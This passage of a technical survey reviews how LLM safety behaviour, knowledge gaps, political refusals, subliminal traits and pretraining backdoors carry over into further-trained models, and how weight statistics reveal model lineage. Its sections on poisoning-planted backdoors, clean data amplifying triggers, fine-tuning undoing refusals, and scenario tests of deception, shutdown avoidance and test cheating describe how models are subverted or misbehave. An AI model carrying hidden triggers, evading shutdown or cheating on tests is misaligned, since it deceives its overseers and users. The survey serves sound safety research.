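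The model lost most of the English truthfulness that post-training had added, but its toxic output in English barely increased. Toxic output in Chinese rose substantially, though it stayed far below the base model's level. General knowledge hardly changed, so a knowledge test would not have revealed the problem.

Part of the increase in toxic output on Chinese prompts may have come from the model switching to a language that its safety training had barely covered, rather than from forgetting that training. The original chat model answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English, while the further-trained model answered 16% in English. The LoRA results fit this explanation. LoRA preserved safety only when it also left the model's behaviour largely unchanged. At a low learning rate, the model still answered mostly in English and 0.79% of its output was toxic. At ten times that rate, it answered 91%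 of prompts in Chinese and 7.97% of its output was toxic.

The other study, *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023), continued the pretraining of both the base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens, then fine-tuned each on about 80,000 pairs of Chinese prompts and responses. On prompts about crime, the model that started from the base version gave unsafe answers 37.5% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the one that started from the chat version. Some of Meta's safety training therefore survived both the continued pretraining and the fine-tuning. It is unclear how much was lost, because the team did not run this test on Meta's original chat model.

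These experiments don't show what happens after 50 or 200 billion tokens. Refusals might continue to weaken, or most of the loss might come early. The downward trend in Guo and colleagues' scores can't be extrapolated to continued pretraining, because each step was a new field with a few thousand examples, not a fixed number of tokens. Newer chat models have also had different safety training from Llama 2, which dates from 2023. To settle the question, someone would have to measure refusals in a current chat model at regular intervals during a long training run, and in both the old and new languages if the run adds one.

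### Mixing in safety data

The simplest remedy is to replay examples of safe behaviour during the further training. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, making 10% of the examples safety data raised the safety score after training on three fields from 43.6 to 64.8, but lowered the score on tests of the new fields by 1.8 points. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports better protection with less data. In that study, further training on chemistry teaching material made all the models easier to jailbreak: specially worded prompts got around their refusals more often. Replaying 5% safety data restored their resistance.

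The wrong safety data can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Paramkusham added the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset for training assistants to be helpful and harmless, to the fine-tuning data. In the two models that refused harmful requests to begin with, the share not refused was on average 9.6 percentage points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma trained on healthcare data, it was 56.5%, compared with 11.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the preferred answers were helpful replies, not refusals, and training Gemma on them alone raised the rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. Results also varied greatly between runs. Three Gemma models given the same finance training with different random seeds failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of requests, so a developer who tested only one run could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

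### Constraining what training can change

SafeAnchor tries to keep training away from the weights that matter for safety. It works in four steps:

1. Using 500 examples of refusals and ordinary helpful answers, it finds the directions in the LoRA weights that most affect those answers. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the effect.
2. During training, it removes most or all of each update's movement along those directions.
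3. It penalises changes in the model's predictions on the safety examples.
4. After each field, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and briefly retrains it if the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%.

If g is the ordinary gradient and the columns of V are the safety directions, the strictest form of the second step is:

$$g_{\text{safe}} = g - VV^{\top}g$$

Strict removal raised the safety score after training on three fields from 43.6 to 79.6, but lowered the average score on tests of the new fields from 62.7 to 58.3. Guo and colleagues then relaxed the constraint in layers that mattered less for safety and added the last two steps. The full method scored 85.2 for safety and 61.4 on the new-field tests, though the second step made each training step about 18% slower.

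RefusalGuard instead freezes the chat model's weights and trains small edits to its activations, penalizing edits along the refusal directions. After training this way on medical exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused about 95% to 96% of harmful requests and answered 77.5% of the medical questions correctly. When trained with LoRA, it answered 79.2% correctly but refused far fewer harmful requests.

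Neither team tried its method in training that updates all the weights. A constraint that lowers performance by one or two points after training on a few thousand examples might lower it more when the model must learn a whole language.

Bach and colleagues' remedy, which requires no safety data, is to leave out the examples with the largest gradients. After ordinary fine-tuning on a sequence of four tasks, Qwen3 4B complied with 16.6% of harmful requests. Training on only the 20% of examples closest to the median gradient reduced this to 6.0%. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients instead reduced it to 3.0% but lowered task performance by another 1.8 points. Discarding four fifths of the data would be a serious drawback for a developer with little data.

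### Repeating post-training

Developers who start from a base model have to do their own safety training, while those who start from a chat model can repeat the safety training it already had. *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (2023) found that safety fine-tuning quickly restored safe behaviour in models that had learned to be biased or toxic. But the models also forgot useful examples they had learned since their original safety training, so developers need to retest new skills as well as refusals.

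Safety training may also have almost no effect. Paramkusham gave each adapted model a round of preference training on 5,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and refusal rates barely changed. The training loss stayed at about 0.693 (ln 2), the value for a model that can't tell the better answer from the worse one. A statement that a model received safety training is therefore weak evidence that it refuses anything.

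### Adding back the chat vector

Huang and colleagues' method is the arithmetic that the Estonian team later used to add Llama's chat training to its model. The chat vector is the difference in weights between a chat model and its base, and the developer adds it to a base model that has undergone continued pretraining:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{continued}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

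When λ is 1, the new model receives the full change that post-training made to the original. If the new developer has enlarged the vocabulary, the embeddings no longer match and have to be left out.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from the team's own Chinese version of Llama 2 13B. The last column is the average over all seven categories in the test.

| Starting model and later steps | Insults | Crime | Privacy and property | Average |
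|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, continued pretraining, fine-tuning | 66.0 | 37.5 | 15.5 | 21.4 |
| Chat, continued pretraining, fine-tuning | 13.0 | 14.5 | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| Base, continued pretraining, chat vector | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Base, continued pretraining, fine-tuning, chat vector | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 3.4 |

Adding the vector after continued pretraining worked better than starting from the chat model, and combining the vector with fine-tuning worked best. A likely reason is that continued pretraining could not weaken safety training that the developer added afterwards.

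The main drawback is that the model may return to the chat model's original language. Without fine-tuning, the team's model answered only 62.6% of the safety prompts in Chinese, and Chinese-LLaMA, another adapted model, answered only 20.9% in Chinese. Halving the vector corrected the language in Chinese-LLaMA but weakened safety, and unsafe answers to prompts about crime rose from 0.5% to 17.0%. When the developer fine-tuned the model first and then used half the vector, the model answered entirely in Chinese and gave unsafe answers no more than 1.5% of the time in any category.

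The right strength therefore depends on the model and what other training it has had. The vector may also restore only some behaviours. The Estonian model, for example, regained its instruction-following but not its resistance to misconceptions. Later researchers have used the same arithmetic to transfer reasoning skills, as in *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025). Meta had not released its safety training data, so Huang and colleagues could not compare the vector with a full repeat of that training, and it remains unclear whether the vector can replace it.

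## What a further-trained model inherits from its base

Refusals come from the last stages of a model's training, and a short round of fine-tuning can weaken them. Other properties come from pretraining, including gaps in the model's knowledge and any hidden behaviour that someone planted at that stage. A developer who downloads the weights inherits all of these, along with numerical patterns that can identify the base model. The longer these properties survive further training, the more an evaluator can learn about the new model by testing its base.

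### Safety material in the pretraining text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different kinds of text. After instruction and safety tuning, all of the models complied with few harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this last step. From the third row down, each row adds something to the row above.

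| Pretraining text | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful passages rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons about why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags inside harmful passages | about 8% |

Removing harmful text made the model less safe, probably because the model never learned to recognise it. The timing of the warning tags also mattered. When the team introduced them only during instruction tuning, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training.

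This is good evidence that safety learned in pretraining can survive a short fine-tuning run on harmless data that undoes ordinary safety tuning. It doesn't show that the protection would survive continued pretraining, where a later developer's web corpus might contain the kind of passages that Maini and colleagues had rewritten or tagged.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues studied the effect of training on text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained base models with 6.9 billion weights and asked them to choose between two actions in scenarios involving, for example, deception or avoiding shutdown. One action in each scenario was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly or well in similar scenarios. The table gives the percentage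 of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

The team then gave all the models the same post-training, which consisted of about 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning followed by preference training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI.

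A later developer can get much of this benefit without repeating the pretraining. Tice and colleagues continued pretraining the ordinary base model on 1 billion tokens, half from documents about aligned AI and half replay. After post-training, this version made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout pretraining. But this also suggests that a parent's good score is easy to change. In the base models, documents added late had a larger effect than documents spread over the whole run, including when the documents were harmful.

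These scores measure which of two written options a model picks, so they are weak evidence of how it would act with real tools. The documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

### Knowledge the parent never learned

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model altogether. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained base models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% to 9% of the total. A more selective version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

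The team tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to such threats. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these right, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

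The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted this for the full 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within several hundred. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of dangerous topics.

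Fine-tuning can remove a model's learned habit of refusing and expose knowledge that is still in its weights. But if the base model never learned a subject, the further-trained model has to learn it from the new text.

That also limits the protection, because a developer could restore the removed knowledge without meaning to. The German medical models described earlier trained on 19 to 25 billion tokens, at least 60 times the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. Only part of a medical corpus would cover the removed subjects, but even a few per cent of one that size would be more text than the attack used.

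The filtered models could also use dangerous information in the prompt, answering the questions well when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a passage in the prompt.

### Political refusals in Japanese models

Chinese regulations require public chatbots to refuse certain political questions. Many developers elsewhere build on Chinese models, so researchers have looked for the same refusals in the resulting models. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) asked 25 models 300 questions about the overthrow of the state, national security and separatism, taken from a Chinese regulatory test set. They required the models to answer in Chinese and counted answers that contained phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model".

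Alibaba's nine Qwen models refused or hedged on 29.7% to 67.0% of the questions, while four models from Meta's Llama series did so on 5.8% on average. For four Japanese models built on Qwen, the rates were 0%, 0%, 11.0% and 35.7%. According to their developers' public information, all four had undergone continued pretraining on Japanese text. That training did not reliably remove the refusals, and it's unclear why two models had none. Some developers may have started from a base model or done more fine-tuning afterwards. Ito and Takaguchi withheld the models' names, so readers can't compare each one with the Qwen model it was built on.

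Counting phrases can give a figure that is too high or too low. Many of the questions ask for help with spreading false information or provoking unrest, which a model might refuse for ordinary safety reasons. One Llama 2 model refused or hedged on 21.3% of the questions. The count also misses political answers that contain no refusal. The Japanese model that scored 11.0% called Taiwan an inseparable part of China when asked about it.

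*Guided Intelligence*, a qualitative China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, looked for this kind of slant in models from ten companies, some of which had built on Chinese models. The study found official Chinese framing in at least some answers from every company's models. It also reports that DeepSeek models altered to stop refusing still gave slanted answers. A developer who removes the refusals and then tests only for refusals could miss the slant.

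Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, passes on less than further training of the original model does. *R1dacted* (2025) found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 inherited its censorship only imperfectly. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a test in which the company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The results are evidence against the fear that Chinese open models spread political ideas through distillation.

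### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger kind of inheritance, called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. The researcher tells a chat model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and asks it to continue lists of random numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers. The researcher then fine-tunes a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without mentioning cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat.

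The effect is much stronger if the teacher and student started from the same model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million number lists written by a Qwen2.5 7B chat model with a preference for cats. A student built on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, compared with a few per cent for a student built on Llama 3.1 8B, which never named it before training.

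Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on shared starting weights. Suppose the teacher's weights are the shared weights plus a small change Δ that makes it prefer cats. Its outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one training step towards the teacher's outputs, with learning rate η, its weights change by

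$$\delta \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta \approx \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The second expression can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the change that gave the teacher its preference and will usually move towards it, even if the outputs are only numbers. This is no longer guaranteed if the student has different starting weights, because its J is then different. The argument applies directly to a teacher that acquired its preference through training. Prompting a teacher doesn't change its weights, so transfer from a prompted teacher needs a further explanation.

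Shared starting weights helped students pick up the teacher's preference but were not essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with small base models from the Pythia series, which includes several versions of the same model trained with different random starting weights and data order. They counted the students that came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did. The last column gives the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

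| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

In a second series, OLMo, starting weights mattered less, but the effect was again by far the strongest when the models shared the same pretrained model. The second row of the table suggests that traits transfer less easily between related models as their training diverges. Long continued pretraining on different corpora might therefore weaken transfer between two models that share a parent, although Tang and colleagues did not test this.

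Other researchers have found no transfer between families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction for any of the three animals tested. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated instructions made a Qwen student much better at counting letters, but did not improve a student built on Nvidia's Nemotron. However, a different base does not fully protect a student. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which traits passed between families through ordinary prose, which can carry more information than lists of numbers.

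Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights, and usually when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. But Tang and colleagues produced it while training all the weights of a 160-million-weight model. The practical risk in continued pretraining is therefore uncertain.

The risk is clearer when a developer fine-tunes a model on answers from a related model, such as a chat model made from the same base, because those answers could pass on traits that no content filter would find. The Estonian team used answers from Gemma to train a model built on Llama, a different base, which should weaken this kind of transfer.

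### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Someone can plant one by adding poisoned documents to the pretraining text, and developers who train the model further would inherit it without knowing.

Studies disagree about whether post-training removes backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that safety training reduced a backdoor's success almost to zero in a model with 6.9 billion weights. But *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites an earlier study in which backdoors planted in OLMo models during pretraining often survived. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and persisted more in larger models. That study used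 a sensitive measure, counting a success if the hidden behaviour appeared in any of 32 attempts. Persistence also depended heavily on how the poisoned text was written, so no single survival rate applies to backdoors in general. These post-training results also don't show whether a backdoor would survive another 50 billion tokens of clean pretraining text.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. They told a chat version of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the same chat model had written for other users without the German instruction. A new student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael,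 and never when it didn't.

In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together. A student that trains on these alone can associate German with the task, and ordinary conversation never brings it out. The clean lists contain the task without any link to German, so the student associates German with the name instead. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model:

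$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

L is the share of the teacher's trait that appears when the trigger is present. There are n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to associating the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 0.76.

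The effect also occurred with a harmful trait. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tasks, each with a prompt that asked only for a passing grade. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When four fifths of the examples were clean and had an ordinary prompt, the rate under the passing-grade prompt rose to 15.7%, but the rate under the ordinary prompt hardly changed.

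In these experiments, Clarke and colleagues briefly fine-tuned small chat models, mostly with LoRA, on clean and poisoned examples mixed in one training set. A developer who continues pretraining a poisoned model adds clean text after the poisoning, and they did not test whether adding clean text later would strengthen a dormant trigger. Their results show that checking datasets separately can miss a backdoor that appears only when a developer combines them.

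### What an evaluator can carry over from the parent

A finding that the base model lacks knowledge of a subject is one of the safer results to apply to the further-trained model, as long as the evaluator knows what the new corpus contains. If the corpus doesn't cover that subject, there is little reason to expect the new model to have learned it. The evaluator has to repeat the test if the corpus is secret or covers related fields, or if the new product can search the web or read documents, since it can then find information the model didn't learn in training.

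The parent's results on behaviour are a less reliable guide to the new model. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), continued pretraining of a model with 3 billion weights on clean text caused only mild changes, and two measures of alignment stayed stable. But the Llama 2 chat model became less truthful in English and more toxic in Chinese after it was adapted to Traditional Chinese. An evaluator can use the parent's scores to decide what to test first, but they can't replace tests of the new model's refusals and political answers in every language it is meant to serve.

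A known fault in the parent is more informative than a clean test result. If the parent has a known backdoor, the evaluator can test the new model with the same trigger and should assume the backdoor is still there until the test shows otherwise. The parent may still have a backdoor even if no one has found one. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poisoned models showed the hidden behaviour in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger, so they would probably have passed an ordinary safety test.

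A base model's low score on a test of dangerous abilities can't be assumed to hold for the further-trained model if the new training covers the same field, since that training is meant to improve the model there. Running the test on both models with the same prompts and software is still useful because it can help show where an ability came from. If only the new model does well, the ability probably came from the second developer's training. If both do well, other models built on the same base may have it too.

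## Testing from the weights whether two models share an origin

An evaluator can only use a parent model's test results if they know which model the parent is, and developers often don't say. If both sets of weights are available, statistical tests can usually establish whether two models started from the same weights, even after a lot of further training. The best of these tests rely on the arbitrary order in which a network's parts are numbered, and don't require the models to have similar abilities or give similar answers.

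### Why the order of hidden units matters

In many current models, the feed-forward network in each layer computes

$$f(x) = D\,\big(\sigma(Gx)\odot Ux\big)$$

Here x is the list of numbers entering the network, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit has one row in the gate matrix G, one row in the up-projection matrix U and one column in the down-projection matrix D. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units in each of its 32 layers. Swapping units 5 and 900 in all three matrices doesn't change the output, because the network adds up the units' contributions and the order of a sum doesn't matter.

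Training doesn't favour any particular order either. The starting weights of every unit come from the same random distribution, and the usual optimisers apply the same update rule to all of them. Suppose unit 5 in one model comes to respond strongly to dates. An independently trained model may also have a unit that responds to dates, but it could be in any of the 11,008 positions. Further training changes the existing weights gradually, so a descendant's unit 5 normally stays more like the parent's unit 5 than like any of the parent's other units.

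### The test, step by step

Zhu and colleagues built a significance test on this fact. Their null hypothesis, the assumption they try to reject, is that the two models began from independent random weights.

The basic version of the test makes copies of the first model with its hidden units in random orders. If the random starting weights had come in a different order, training would have produced one of these copies instead, so each copy was as likely as the original. The test then measures how similar the original and each copy are to the second model. If the two models are independent, the original is no more likely than any copy to be the most similar. With 99 copies, it has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first, so if it does, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true) is 0.01. Much smaller p-values would require far more copies and a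 lot of computation.

A faster version avoids the copies:

1. It takes the matrix U from the same layer of both models and computes the cosine similarity of every row in one with every row in the other. This is 1 for rows that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated rows.
2. It pairs the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. It measures how well the row numbers within the pairs agree, using Spearman's rank correlation r.
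4. It converts r to a statistic t, and t to a p-value.
5. It combines the p-values from all the layers.

The formulas for the third and fourth steps are

$$r = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}\big(\pi(i)-i\big)^2}{h\,(h^2-1)}, \qquad t = r\sqrt{\frac{h-2}{1-r^2}}$$

where h is the number of hidden units and π(i) is the row of the second model paired with row i of the first. If a network had only four units and the pairing swapped the last two, the sum would be 2 and r would be 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. If every row were paired with the row of the same number, r would be 1.

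With 11,008 units, even a weak correlation is strong evidence. If r is only 0.1,

$$t = 0.1\times\sqrt{\frac{11{,}006}{0.99}} \approx 10.5$$

For independent models, the chance of a t this large is less than 1 in 10²⁵. The test would still detect the relationship even if most units were paired with the wrong partner. The correlation between independent models is typically about 0.01, positive or negative.

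Finally, Zhu and colleagues combine the layers' p-values using Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. If each of 32 layers had an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 1 in 60 million. Fisher's method is valid here because the units in each layer can be reordered separately, so the layers provide independent evidence when the null hypothesis is true.

The resulting p-values are exact, provided that the first model's starting weights had no preferred order and its training treated all units alike. An optimiser that gave units different learning rates based on their index would break the second condition, but developers have no obvious reason to use one. The proof requires no assumptions about how the second model was trained. A developer who knows how their own model was made can therefore rely on a low p-value without trusting the other developer. A high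 p-value is less conclusive, because the other developer may have rearranged the weights after training.

### Results on published models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the architecture of Llama 7B. Six had been trained from scratch, and the other 15 were built on those six. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. The table shows some of the results for Llama 2 7B.

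| Compared model | Relation to Llama 2 7B | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, first generation | Independent | 0.60 |
| Amber | Independent | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | Independent | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Fine-tuned for chat | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama 7B | Continued pretraining on code | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Continued pretraining on code, then mathematics | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Llemma is the most relevant case for continued pretraining. Its developers started from Code Llama, which was itself built from Llama 2. The two rounds of training after Llama 2 used about 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the amount used to train Llama 2, but the test still gave a p-value too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

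Comparing the models' predictions would have been misleading, because Code Llama's next-token probabilities differed more from those of Llama 2, the model it was trained from, than did those of Amber or the first Llama, which are unrelated to Llama 2. Raw distances between weights can mislead in the same way, according to earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite. But they could separate related from unrelated models by comparing each pair's distance with the distances for reordered copies, which show how large a distance to expect by chance for that pair.

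The test also helped trace Miqu, a 70-billion-weight model of disputed origin that leaked from Mistral. Comparing it with Llama 2 70B gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, so the two models almost certainly share an origin. Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same architecture but separate starting weights, gave a p-value of 0.57.

To look for false positives, the team trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same data, but in a different order and from different random starting weights. They compared the two after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The p-values from the test on U ranged from 0.64 to 0.82, so near-identical training did not make the two independent models look related.

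An investigator should still set a much stricter threshold than the usual 0.05, which would flag about seven of the 141 unrelated pairs by chance. In these results, the test would detect the related pairs even at a much stricter threshold.

### When the architecture has changed

The test needs two models with the same number of hidden units, in an order that nobody has deliberately changed. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for models that don't meet these conditions. It runs ordinary text through both models and records the activity of each hidden unit before the gate and up-projection signals are multiplied together. It then pairs the units of the two models twice, once by their gate signals and once by their up-projection signals, and measures how well the two pairings agree:

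$$\phi = \text{Spearman}\big(\text{pairing by } G,\ \text{pairing by } U\big)$$

A unit's gate row and up-projection row have to stay together for the network to work. If unit 5 of the parent has become unit 700 of the descendant, matching the two models' gate rows should pair 5 with 700, and so should matching their up-projection rows. The two pairings therefore agree for related models even if the units have been reordered. If one network is narrower, the test pads it with zeros.

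However, the p-value is no longer proven to be valid. Reordering the first model's units changes both pairings in the same way and leaves their agreement unchanged, so the argument about equally likely copies no longer applies. In principle, two independent models could develop units with such similar functions that both pairings agree.

The evidence that this doesn't happen in practice is good but incomplete. Scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and every related pair scored below 10⁻³⁰⁷. For the two models trained on the same data, the score fell from 0.81 after 100 million tokens to 0.44, 0.34 and finally 0.03 after 18 billion. Four numbers can easily fall in order by chance, but 18 billion tokens is a small fraction of a normal pretraining run, so a much longer run would be a useful check.

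The second test also applies to models without gated networks. The researchers train a gated network to imitate each model's feed-forward network, then compare the two imitations. GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it scored about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, while GPT-2 and the original GPT, which are independent, scored 0.36. They also replaced the feed-forward networks in Vicuna one at a time with new ones twice as wide, trained from random weights to reproduce the old outputs. The test still connected every replaced layer to Llama 2.

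### Locating inherited layers

The second test can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, so it can show which parts a model inherited. Zhu and colleagues used it this way on the small Llama 3.2 models that Meta pruned from Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B with each of the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B takes 896 tests. The team counted a score below 0.0001 as a match, so fewer than one false match would be expected by chance across all of them.

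All 28 layers of the smaller model had a match, in the original order. The missing layers were 11, 17, 23 and 29, so Meta apparently removed every sixth layer from the later part of the network. Meta also reduced the hidden units in each layer from 14,336 to 8,192. In the first layer, the pairing showed that the remaining units came from throughout the original network, not from one block. For Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta cut down further, the test found the origin of 13 of the 16 layers.

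As in Solar Open 2, matrices in the same layer can have different origins. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid-architecture model, contains some parts from Mistral 7B. In its first layer, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁹⁰ for the attention query matrix but 0.72 for the up-projection matrix.

### Comparing models through their embeddings

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses different parts of the model. It starts with the token embeddings, because most pairs of models share many tokens even if their vocabularies differ. Each row of an embedding matrix belongs to a token, and each column to one of the dimensions in which the model represents text. The method compares the two models' columns over the shared tokens and pairs them one to one, which shows how the dimensions of one model correspond to those of the other. It also checks whether any columns have changed sign. For this matching, 100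 shared tokens are enough.

After putting the dimensions in the same order, the method compares the query and key matrices in each layer's attention block. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which in its simplest form is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle K_X,K_Y\rangle}{\lVert K_X\rVert\,\lVert K_Y\rVert},\qquad K_X=XX^{\top}$$

X and Y are the centred matrices from the two models. K_X contains the dot product of every pair of rows in X, and K_Y does the same for Y. The score is the cosine similarity between K_X and K_Y. If someone multiplies X by a rotation R, the score doesn't change, because K_X becomes XRRᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ. This matters because certain rotations of the query and key matrices don't change the model's output. The method corrects CKA for a bias in finite samples, then averages the scores over all layers.

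Zeng and colleagues tested 60 related pairs of models and 90 unrelated pairs drawn from 20 models. The related pairs included ten for each of six kinds of change: fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, pruning, upcycling and the addition of images or sound. The highest similarity between unrelated models was 1.5%, while typical fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B scored over 99% against the original. The method separated all the related pairs from all the unrelated ones, and each comparison took less than 30 seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

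The table shows some of the results for models with continued pretraining. Each score is the number of standard deviations between a pair's similarity and the average for unrelated pairs. HuRef is an older method that also uses the weights, comparing products of certain matrices.

| Original model | Further-trained model | Additional tokens | AWM | HuRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llemma 7B | 700 billion | 250 | 8.2 |
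| Gemma 7B | CodeGemma 7B | 500 billion | 269 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 2B | CodeGemma 2B | 500 billion | 198 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 1 trillion | 178 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.5 trillion | 135 | 0.6 |

Fine-tuned models scored about 354 on average, so extended continued pretraining weakens the signal, but the signal was still very clear after 5.5 trillion tokens, more than 100 times as many as the Estonian team used. HuRef could no longer distinguish the two Qwen models from unrelated ones. REEF, which compares activations, also did much worse than AWM.

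These scores can't be reliably converted to probabilities. Ninety pairs of unrelated models are too few to establish how their similarities are distributed far from the centre, so the extremely small p-value that a bell curve would give for a score of 135 isn't reliable. Finding no errors in 90 pairs is also compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3%, and the pairs overlap, which makes them less informative than 90 separate ones.

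*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reduces each model to eight numbers that describe how evenly its gate matrices spread their strength over different directions. The method made no mistakes on 29 pairs. The lowest similarity between a model and its ordinary derivatives was 0.97, and the highest between unrelated models was 0.23. This small test overstated the method's accuracy, because on a larger set of 120 pairs, with a threshold of 0.9, it found only 90% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged four of the 90 unrelated ones (4.44%). Unrelated models can show a similar pattern in eight numbers much more easily than in thousands of matched rows.

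### Why long training leaves the orientation intact

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) offers an explanation for why tests can still work after trillions of tokens of continued pretraining. Rotating the dimensions of a whole model consistently, with every matrix adjusted to match, leaves its output unchanged. Since the loss doesn't change along these directions, its gradient along them is zero and training doesn't push the model that way. The weights can therefore change a great deal while the model's overall orientation stays where the random starting values put it.

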